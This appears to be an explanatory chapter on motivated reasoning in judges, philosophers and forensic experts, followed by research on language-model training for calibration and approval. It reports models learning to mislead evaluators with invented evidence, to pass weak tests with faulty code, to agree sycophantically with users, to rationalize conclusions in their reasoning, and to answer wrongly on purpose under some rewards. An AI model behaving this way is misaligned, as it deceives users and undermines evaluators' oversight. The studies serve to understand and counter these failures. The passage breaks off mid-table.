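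Another objection is that nothing depended on the rulings, whereas a judge in a real case may face publicity and angry voters. But the members of the public had nothing at stake either, and they still took sides. The judges also knew that researchers were studying legal reasoning, which may have made them more careful than usual.

In other experiments, by Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie, judges ruled more favourably for sympathetic people than for unsympathetic ones. Kahan and colleagues reply that the details that aroused sympathy were often legally relevant. In one problem, a law allowed marijuana for people with a debilitating condition. The sympathetic defendant had severe pain from bone cancer, while the unsympathetic one had occasional mild seizures that were not debilitating. A judge with no feelings about either man could therefore have treated them differently.

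### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Moral philosophers are also trained to separate relevant considerations from irrelevant ones. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested whether this training protects them from being swayed by the order in which they read a set of moral problems, which should not matter.

Some of the problems were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway railway car is about to kill five people. In one version, called Switch, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, called Push, you can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. Most people think pushing is worse. But people who read Push first tend to judge Switch more harshly, so they are more likely to rate the two acts as equally bad. Philosophers' judgments shifted with the order about as much as other people's.

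The order also seemed to influence which general principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of the double effect, it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect, which would justify treating Push as worse than Switch. Among philosophers who read Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first.

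Philosophers often revise a principle to fit their judgments about particular cases, which is reasonable if the judgments are sound. Here the judgments depended partly on the order of the questions, and some philosophers apparently adopted a principle that justified those judgments. This would be rationalization even though nobody wanted a particular answer.

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then gave philosophers a better chance to resist bias. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to use the time to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

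Across all participants, 24% rated Switch and Push as equally bad when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. Neither the extra time for reflection nor being a philosopher reduced this effect. Philosophers who claimed expertise on the trolley problem, or said they already had a stable opinion about it, were no more consistent. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who gave equal ratings to Switch and the case they had compared it with was 26% in one order and 56% in the other. For the remaining philosophers, the shares were 42% and 52%. The larger difference among specialists may have been due to chance, but there was no sign that order affected them less.

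The same participants also chose between two programmes for responding to a disaster. In one version, a disease would kill 800 people unless someone acted. The first programme would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone, so both would save 200 on average. Other participants read descriptions of the same programmes that gave the number of people who would die.

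| Wording | Philosophers who chose the gamble | Other academics who chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| How many would be saved | 32% | 43% |
| How many would die | 79% | 83% |

These answers are for the disaster each person read first. This influence of wording is called a framing effect. Most of the philosophers had heard of framing effects, but knowing about them did not reduce their influence.

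The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that the responses may be rational. If "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" could mean at least 400, the certain option sounds better in the first wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their results. Each person also answered a second problem with the opposite wording, and the wording influenced those answers less, even though its meaning should not have changed. Experts on framing effects would also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact.

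Evidence that philosophers adjust their principles is weaker. The 2015 study did not reproduce the earlier result: 59% endorsed the doctrine of the double effect after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. However, only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a firm conclusion. Philosophers' views on another principle did shift. Among those who had read about dropping a person through a trapdoor, 32% later said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22% of those who had read about pushing him. Other academics showed no clear change. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on Daily Nous, a website for philosophers, reports that later studies have confirmed the order effects on particular cases.

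Philosophers may have done worse than judges because they faced a different kind of influence. A judge can notice that a defendant is an aid worker and remember that this is irrelevant, but a philosopher who reads Push first can't tell how she would have answered if she had read Switch first. Lawyers also largely agreed about the two statutes, whereas the philosophers had no agreed answer to the trolley problem. Judges might do no better with the philosophers' questions. Kahan and colleagues note that judges have only limited resistance to some other biases, such as letting an arbitrary number influence an estimate.

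### Experts who know which side hired them

Philosophers have little reason to prefer one answer to the trolley problem, but a forensic psychologist knows which answer the side that hired her wants. Some American courts can keep sex offenders confined after their sentences end if they seem likely to reoffend, and both sides may hire experts to assess that risk. Palo Alto University describes a study of such trials in which the agreement between opposing experts' scores for the same offender was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement. The differences consistently favoured the side that had hired each expert.

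Those trials can't show that being hired changes an expert's opinion, because lawyers look for experts who already tend to agree with them (Association for Psychological Science, *Predicting Sexual Crime*). To remove this effect, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues randomly assigned experts to a side without telling them they were in an experiment (*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, 2013).

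The researchers offered experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a free two-day workshop on assessing sex offenders. In exchange, the experts agreed to do paid work for what they thought was a state agency reviewing many cases. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. They earned $400 a day whatever scores they gave, but the researchers hinted that more work might follow if the consultation went well. The 108 experts included in the final analysis all assessed the same four offenders from the same files.

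The experts scored offenders on two instruments. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) requires them to judge a person's character, such as whether he is glib or superficially charming. The Static-99R relies mostly on facts they can look up, such as the offender's age and previous convictions. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defence.

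The side that experts believed had hired them affected their PCL-R scores more than their Static-99R scores. *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) found a statistically significant difference between the two sides' Static-99R scores for only one of the four offenders. The same experts used both instruments to score the same files for the same client, so differences in skill or incentives can't explain why the effect was stronger on the PCL-R. The most likely reason is that the PCL-R left them more discretion, because rating how charming someone seems takes more judgment than counting the convictions in a file.

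But a structured instrument can't remove discretion from the rest of the assessment. To turn a Static-99R score into a risk of reoffending, an expert has to choose a group of past offenders for comparison, and the same score implies a higher risk if that group is high-risk. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes a survey that asked 109 evaluators about this choice. Evaluators who worked for the prosecution were much more likely to favour the high-risk group. Lawyers had chosen these experts in the usual way, so the survey can't separate the influence of being hired from lawyers' choice of sympathetic experts.

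Murrie and Boccaccini later sent participants the scores they had given in the experiment so they could compare themselves with the others. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the experts still thought other people were the biased ones. Those in public jobs suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. An individual expert did have some reason to doubt that she was biased, because she had worked for only one side and couldn't know what scores she would have given for the other. An above-average score might have been her honest opinion.

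### A client and a code of ethics

Forensic experts also have professional norms, but these did not prevent the bias. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie says their ethical codes require them to treat every case objectively, whichever side has hired them. Neither the judges nor the forensic experts had quick feedback on outcomes, so such feedback can't explain why the judges did better.

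One difference between judges and forensic experts is how specific their norms are. Judges learn in legal training which facts to ignore, but a psychologist can't work out how charming an offender is from a duty to be objective. In Lord, Lepper and Preston's experiment, telling participants to be objective also had no effect on how they assessed research that challenged their views. Discretion alone doesn't explain why judges and forensic experts differ, because both statutes were worded loosely enough to give judges plenty of room to favour their own side.

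The other difference is that the forensic experts had paying clients and knew which conclusion would please them. Research on accountability suggests that people tend to move towards the known views of their audience. A judge is supposed to have no client, and the lawyers in Kahan's study had none because they were playing the part of a judge. They might not have stayed impartial if the aid workers had hired them before asking whether a water container was debris.

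## Language models rewarded for correct answers and for stating their confidence

Judges and forensic experts seldom find out whether they were right. But developers can score a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on each of thousands of practice questions, and they choose what earns a high score. They can also train two copies of the same model on the same questions and change only the feedback, which is impossible with physicians.

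Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm makes highly rewarded responses more likely. For tasks with a known answer, such as mathematics problems, they can use a verifiable reward. A program compares the model's answer with the correct one and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The model usually writes out some reasoning first, called a chain of thought, but the program checks only the final answer.

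### Why a reward of 1 or 0 favours guessing

If a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, its expected reward is 0.6 whether it states a confidence of 60%, claims certainty or gives no confidence. "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right does better on average. Unlike a bridge player, the model loses no more for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one.

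*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that Adam Kalai and colleagues proposed in *Nature* the same year. A correct answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1−t), where t is a chosen threshold. If t is 75%, a wrong answer scores −3, so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. But a user who gets an answer under this rule learns only that the model's chance of being right was probably above the threshold, not how far above.

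### A penalty for the wrong confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model state its confidence in each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward for correctness. If the stated confidence is q, a correct answer earns 1 − (1−q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

Let p be the chance that the answer is right. As in the rain example, the expected Brier penalty is (q−p)² + p(1−p). Subtracting it from p, the expected reward for correctness, leaves

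p² − (q−p)²

The second term is zero when q = p, so the best policy is to state the true chance of being right. With p = 0.6, the expected reward is 0.36 at a stated confidence of 60% and 0.20 at 100%.

The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct, because an answer with probability p of being correct earns p squared on average when the model states the best confidence. An answer with a 60% chance earns 0.36, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% avoids the penalty but earns 0. If the reward were the Brier penalty alone, that answer would still earn 0, while the 60% answer would earn −0.24 at best, so the model would do better by answering wrongly on purpose.

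Not every proper scoring rule works in place of the Brier penalty. The logarithmic rule charges −ln q for a correct answer and −ln(1−q) for a wrong one, and it has no upper limit. At p = 0.5, with an honest confidence of 50%, the expected reward is

0.5 + ln 0.5 ≈ −0.19

An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, earns 0, which is better. Raising the bonus for a correct answer helps with most questions but not all, because however large the bonus is, the expected penalty outweighs it when p is small enough.

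Tan and colleagues show that rewards without this flaw are equivalent to Kalai's quiz played at many thresholds at once. Stating 70% confidence counts as answering at every threshold below 70% and declining at every threshold above it.

### The same model under two rewards

Damani and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and trained copies of it on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers deleted one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have to answer without enough information. They trained other copies on 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested each copy on its own kind of task and on several others, including trivia and science.

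To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy. An error of 0.37 means confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average.

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
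| HotpotQA: with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: with Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

After the model was trained on HotpotQA for correctness only, its accuracy and calibration error added up to 100% both on HotpotQA and on other tasks. It must have stated near-certainty almost every time, so its calibration error equaled the share of answers it got wrong. Before training, the sum was about 93%. Stated confidence therefore seems to have risen by about seven points on both kinds of task, while accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA and by less than one point on the others. Stone and Opel's art students had a similar problem after their lecture.

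The Brier penalty almost eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On other tasks it roughly halved the error, to 21 points, which is still poor calibration.

A model that stated its average accuracy, 62%, for every HotpotQA answer would also have a low calibration error, with a Brier score of about 0.235. The trained model's score of 0.21 was only slightly better. But it had gained some resolution, since it gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, after ordinary training. On the other tasks the figure was 68%, so resolution carried over better than calibration did.

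The researchers also checked whether the model's confidence in competing answers to the same question added up to more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on unfamiliar tasks. Tetlock's experts had made the same error when they judged detailed scenarios for Quebec.

The comparison is slightly unfair because the model with ordinary training had never been trained to state its confidence. When the researchers had it first write an analysis of its possible mistakes, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, a much smaller improvement than rewarding calibration produced.

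### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

In July 2026 Tan and colleagues tested whether models really learn to answer wrongly when the reward makes it worthwhile. They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B), an even smaller model, with different rewards. These are its accuracies on their version of the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 43% | 21% |
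| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the Brier penalty is doubled, an answer that is certain to be wrong earns more reward than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50%. With the logarithmic penalty, the cut-off is about 65%. Losses were also larger with the logarithmic penalty, and proportionally they were largest on hard questions. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0%. The logarithmic penalty favours this response even on questions the model would get right 60% of the time, though some users might welcome it on questions the model would probably get wrong.

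The incentive did not always have this effect. Doubling the Brier penalty hardly changed accuracy on one set of mathematics problems, BigMath, even on hard problems that the model solved only a third of the time and could have earned more reward by giving up on. On another set, DeepMath, it reduced accuracy to almost zero. Accuracy also fell under one reward that mathematically favours honest attempts, from 53% to 33% on easy DeepMath problems. A proof can show which behaviour earns the most reward, but training may produce a different behaviour.

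Proper scoring rules also differ in how heavily they penalize errors in each direction. Some penalize a confidence that is ten points too high more than one that is ten points too low. Tan and colleagues found that models tended to err in the direction that was penalized less, and that rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfidence. A developer who fears confident mistakes could therefore choose a rule that penalizes overconfidence more, but this would resemble a doctor's habit of raising probabilities out of caution. Users would have to know about the resulting bias to correct for it.

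### Asking about the reasoning as well

Damani and colleagues' reward takes no account of how the model reached its answer. In October 2026 Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, added a second stated confidence, this time in the reasoning. When the answer is right, their reward penalises any gap between the two confidences. When it is wrong, the reward penalises high confidence in the reasoning too. They trained several models on mathematics, including Qwen3-8B, a newer open model:

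| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 0.42 | 51.4% | 0.34 |
| Correctness only | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 |
| With Brier penalty | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 |

Ordinary training made this model worse at unfamiliar tasks and more overconfident about them. The Brier penalty again helped, and RL-ARC helped a little more. But in another model, a version of Llama, accuracy in mathematics was 59.5% with ordinary training, 52.1% with the Brier penalty and 56.7% with RL-ARC. Training for calibration can therefore reduce accuracy more than Damani and colleagues' results suggest.

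RL-ARC's extra penalties also give the model an incentive to understate its confidence. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and each extra penalty has the same weight as the Brier penalty. Even if the model states the confidence in its reasoning that minimizes the extra penalties, they still add an expected 0.24 times the square of the answer's confidence. The model then minimizes its total expected penalty by stating an answer confidence of 0.6/1.24, or about 48%. This incentive would improve an overconfident model's calibration even if the model learned nothing about which answers were likely to be wrong. In Qwen3-8B, confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones better under RL-ARC, but in Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC made no difference to this separation on unfamiliar tasks.

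A calibration reward can also cover several answers. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to list three possible diagnoses for a patient, each with a confidence. It produced more correct diagnoses than three separate attempts by a model trained to give one, but its first choice was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-diagnosis model.

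### Learning from events that have happened

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to forecast real events rather than solve mathematics problems, whose answers exist before the model starts. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and added 100,000 automatically generated ones. For each question, the model, which had 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability. Its main reward was the negative Brier score. That reward is safe here because each question specifies the event, so the model can't choose one that is certain not to happen.

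The training algorithm could still make the model overconfident despite the scoring rule. A standard method called GRPO has the model answer each question several times, compares each reward with the group's average, and divides the difference by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model forecasts 90% once and 100% once. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.01. If it doesn't, the 100% forecast scores worse by 0.19. The 90% forecast therefore has the better average score. But dividing by the spread makes the small difference count as much as the large one, so training favors the 100% forecast, which scores better nine times out of ten.

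With the standard method, 39% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 8% without the division. In one forecast, the overconfident version wrote "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". Damani and colleagues also left out the division.

Turtel and colleagues tested the model on 1,265 Polymarket questions from after the training period. They combined seven of its forecasts for each question and compared it with o1, then one of OpenAI's leading models:

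| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat the much larger o1 but not the people betting on Polymarket. An average calibration error of nine points typically adds only about 0.01 to a Brier score, so better calibration probably explains less than half of the model's improvement. The model also seems to have become better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, unlike Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees, who never saw individual outcomes.

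The researchers showed the model each question only once, in date order, because on repeated passes it learned what had happened instead of how to forecast. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this problem by training on live questions as they resolve. It also describes an earlier project that used a Brier reward on a model with 120 billion parameters and improved its forecasts.

### Machine forecasters in 2026

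In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting tournaments, projected that AI systems could overtake its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. The gap closed sooner. In a tournament on events between January and May, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of a team of AI systems on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal performance, the AI team scored −1.25, with a margin of error of about 3.6 either way. The previous year's AI team had scored −20. But nine of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

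In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its own test, ForecastBench. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, says parity meant the test could not statistically distinguish the two. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth. The human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and the questions covered only about four months.

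These successes are weak evidence that calibration rewards help. A bot that one man in Texas built in less than 150 hours won the cup, and much of the recent progress comes from improvements in general-purpose models. Many forecasting systems combine several such models and let them search the news. Developers can also test a system on past questions, giving it only the information available at the time, then change its instructions and run it again. Human forecasters can't retry a question this way once they know the outcome.

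Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems. It also reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Nobody can score such a forecast unless the condition comes true, so these questions provide less feedback to learn from.

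Tournament scores combine calibration with resolution, so they don't show how well calibrated a system is. A badly overconfident AI team would have struggled to come so close to the professionals, but a team's combined forecast can hide its members' overconfidence, as the average of Tetlock's hedgehogs did. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that AI forecasters are still sometimes too confident in their reasoning. Lee and Lee (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's stated confidence, before their training, had an average error of 42 points in mathematics and 34 on other tasks. But Qwen3-8B is far smaller than the leading systems, so its figures can't be used to estimate theirs.

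### Whether the reasons produced the number

A model earns the same verifiable reward for a right answer whether it reasoned soundly, made two mistakes that happened to cancel out, or rationalized by writing a chain of thought that only justifies an answer it would have given anyway. Training therefore makes all three kinds of text more likely. Adding a Brier penalty doesn't change this, because the penalty depends only on the stated confidence and on whether the answer was right.

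Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that coherent reasoning may not support the conclusion that follows it. This is especially hard to notice in a forecast, because nobody yet knows the outcome. Turtel and colleagues reduced the reward when an explanation was missing and could increase it for a good one, but even a good explanation may not be how the model reached its forecast. Lee and Lee's reward depends on the model's own confidence in its reasoning and does not check the individual steps. They assessed the reasoning separately and found that it had improved, but the judge was another language model, which they acknowledge made mistakes.

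Damani and colleagues' trained model normally wrote an analysis of its doubts before stating its confidence as a number. When they told it to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09, still far below the 0.37 of ordinary training, which suggests that most of the improvement did not depend on the written doubts. In mathematics, the analyses were often generic and did not refer to particular steps of the solution, yet calibration error was only 0.10.

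The analyses still had some use. When the researchers first trained the mathematics model on 500 more specific examples, its confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But when a model lists doubts and then gives a well-calibrated confidence of 70%, a user still can't assume that those doubts lowered the number.

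## Language models rewarded for approval or for a fixed conclusion

Rewards for correctness and calibration both need a known answer to check against. Many requests have none, so developers also train models on human approval. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of responses and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Like a forensic expert with a paying client, a model trained this way is rewarded for pleasing its audience, whether or not what it writes is true.

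### More approval, but hardly more correct answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affected human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two small models, each with 7 billion parameters. One chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. The other model wrote computer programs, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. Evaluators earned more when they judged correctly.

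For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One predicted people's judgments of this kind of argument, and the other predicted which chatbot responses people preferred in general. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because the students mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
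|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up choosing between the two answers less accurately than chance. The evaluators told the researchers what had persuaded them. Both the trained and untrained models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more plausible, and it no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs that passed the students' own tests but failed the full set.

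Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled evaluators far less often.

### A grader that never saw the story

In 2026 Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll challenged these findings in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They found that the training code cut the passages off so early that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, according to another language model that compared the full and shortened versions. The model being trained could seldom find the right answer, and the reward model could not check it because it didn't see the passage, so training could improve little except how convincing the arguments sounded. When they reran the original code, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the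 time, whatever the question.

They then repaired the setup for the general-preference reward by supplying the full passages, switching to a newer model and having it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from the passages. But even without the passages, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. It had fallen in their rerun of the original experiment, so the older model or its instructions must have contributed to that decline.

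The critics did not repeat the human study or repair the other two setups. They found a milder version of the same problem in programming, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that they deliberately limited the evaluators' information, because real evaluators often lack the time to check a long text. That is true of many evaluators, but it means the experiment shows what approval training can do when the grader can't check the answer, and is poor evidence about graders who can. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from their own users.

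### When the reward favours agreement

Approval can also teach a model sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's belief even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this should happen. In the usual mathematical description of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose a model has only two possible responses to a user who is wrong, one that agrees and one that corrects him. Then

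new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(βd)

where d is how much more reward agreement earns than correction, and β is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If the model agrees 20% of the time before training, its odds of agreeing are 0.25. With βd = 1, the odds rise to 0.68, and it now agrees about 40% of the time. With βd = −1, when correction earns more, it agrees only 8% of the time. A model that almost never agreed to begin with changes little. If it started at 1%, the same push towards agreement would take it to less than 3%.

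The same training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which response people tend to prefer. Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken suggestion to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for 30–40% of the prompts.

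The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made sycophancy more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. But a model that had gone through full approval training was more sycophantic overall than before, although the average reward favoured correction on most prompts. The average can fail to predict the effect of hard training, which favours the very highest-scoring responses, because a few of those may be flattering.

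Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, but have not tested this.

### Rewarded for one choice and told to make the other

A model trained on approval learns many different ways to please, so it is hard to say which conclusion its reasoning is biased towards. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) chose the conclusion themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B on about 240 questions that offered a choice between a small payoff now and a larger one later. The model wrote its reasoning and then a recommendation. In one version, it earned a reward of 1 for recommending the immediate payoff and 0 otherwise. Apart from a small penalty for responses in the wrong format, the reward did not depend on the reasoning.

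In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every question, and the researchers trained it on the best and worst of these. They then tested it on about 60 new questions, with written principles in the prompt that favoured the larger, later payoff. Over the ten rounds, the model followed these principles less and less, and its reasoning became more strained. In one response, it played down the principle of creating the most value by remarking, "I may not even need it in a year".

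The researchers trained another copy to prefer the later payoff and gave it principles that favoured the immediate one. They did the same with safe and risky options. Strained reasoning increased in all four cases, so the increase didn't depend on which option they rewarded.

To measure motivated reasoning, Howe and Carroll gave a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the principles, the question and the reasoning. They described motivated reasoning and some signs of it, such as vague statements and jumps in logic, and asked for a score from 1 (entirely genuine) to 5 (entirely motivated). One of the two researchers then scored 50 responses from the eighth round. His score matched the model's exactly in 27 cases and was within one point in 46. In one case, one of them gave a 1 and the other a 5. When the researchers reduced the five scores to two categories, agreement beyond chance was 0.80,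 where 1 is perfect. Llama 3 8B itself had been a much worse judge in an earlier attempt.

This check covered one of the tasks, and the human scorer knew what the experiment was meant to find. The scores may also partly reflect disobedience, because almost any argument will look strained if the response discusses a principle and then recommends the opposite. The scores rose as obedience fell, so they aren't a separate measure of how good the reasoning was.

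The wording of the main test may also have contributed to the result. The researchers asked the model what it thought the right answer was before taking it through the principles, so it had already committed to an answer. When they just told the model to follow the principles, it did so more often. Strained reasoning still usually increased during training, but less steadily.

Reasoning of this kind can mislead a reader. A small model correctly flagged some answers as violations but approved them when it also saw the reasoning. A larger model rarely made this mistake.

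Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on a single small model. They deliberately created the conflict by having every training question reward the tendency that the principles later opposed. They doubt that a leading developer would train a model on only such examples, and they don't know what would happen if just 5% of the examples were like this.

### Signs before the reasoning starts

If a model has effectively settled on an answer before it reasons, its internal activity (the numbers it computes as it reads and writes) may contain evidence of this. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for such evidence in three small models, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, using multiple-choice questions from four collections covering academic subjects, algebra, science and common sense.

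Each model answered every question once without a hint and again with hints pointing to each option. The hint could be an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a hidden label marking one option as correct. Mirtaheri and Belkin called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway. The written reasoning often looks the same in both cases, because it supports the option without mentioning the hint.

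The researchers then trained separate programs, called probes, to distinguish these cases using only the model's internal activity. They trained one probe for each combination of model, question collection and type of hint, usually with 3,200 questions, and tested it on questions not used in training. For hints from an expert or a label, they left out responses that openly mentioned the hint.

The probes could partly predict whether a response would be motivated before the model had written any reasoning. Given a random motivated response and a random non-motivated one, they scored the motivated one higher 65–82% of the time, depending on the model, questions and hints, compared with 50% by chance. These early probes distinguished motivated responses from aligned ones about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that was given the finished reasoning. Probes that used the activity at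 the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

In one test on Qwen3-8B, the researchers also used a probe to identify which option an expert had hinted at. The probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, hardly better than chance in the middle, and right 95% of the time near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it approaches its answer. But in general, probes could identify the hint even when the model had ignored it, so being able to recover the hint doesn't show that it influenced the answer.

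The early probes may also be detecting something simpler than a plan to rationalize, such as the model's uncertainty about the answer. An uncertain model is probably easier to sway, so a probe could succeed by detecting uncertainty alone. The researchers did not establish which features their probes relied on.

Switching answers can also be reasonable. Someone who is unsure and hears an expert's opinion has a good reason to change her mind, and she would be at fault only if her explanation left the expert out. The most effective hint, the supposed earlier answer, came with a request to explain the reasoning behind it, which is close to asking for a rationalization.

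### Whether capability makes it worse

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed on whether models rationalize more as they become more capable, partly because "more capable" can mean a larger model or one that reasons at length before it answers.

Shapira and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which larger models tended to be more sycophantic, but in Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiment the smallest model switched to the hinted answer most often. That model came from a different developer than the other two, so its training may explain the result just as well as its size. Shapira and colleagues' equation suggests one way capability could help: a model that is nearly certain of the facts rarely agrees with a false belief to begin with, so approval training has little to amplify. But a larger model may also be better at predicting what a user wants to hear.

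Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, compared six models with and without written reasoning. They used about 3,000 questions with known answers and attributed a wrong suggestion either to the user or to a Stanford professor. The table shows how often each model gave up an answer it had got right and adopted the suggestion instead:

| Model | User's suggestion, without → with reasoning | Professor's suggestion, without → with reasoning |
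|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% → 17% | 16% → 25% |
| o3-mini | 5% → 1% | 22% → 12% |
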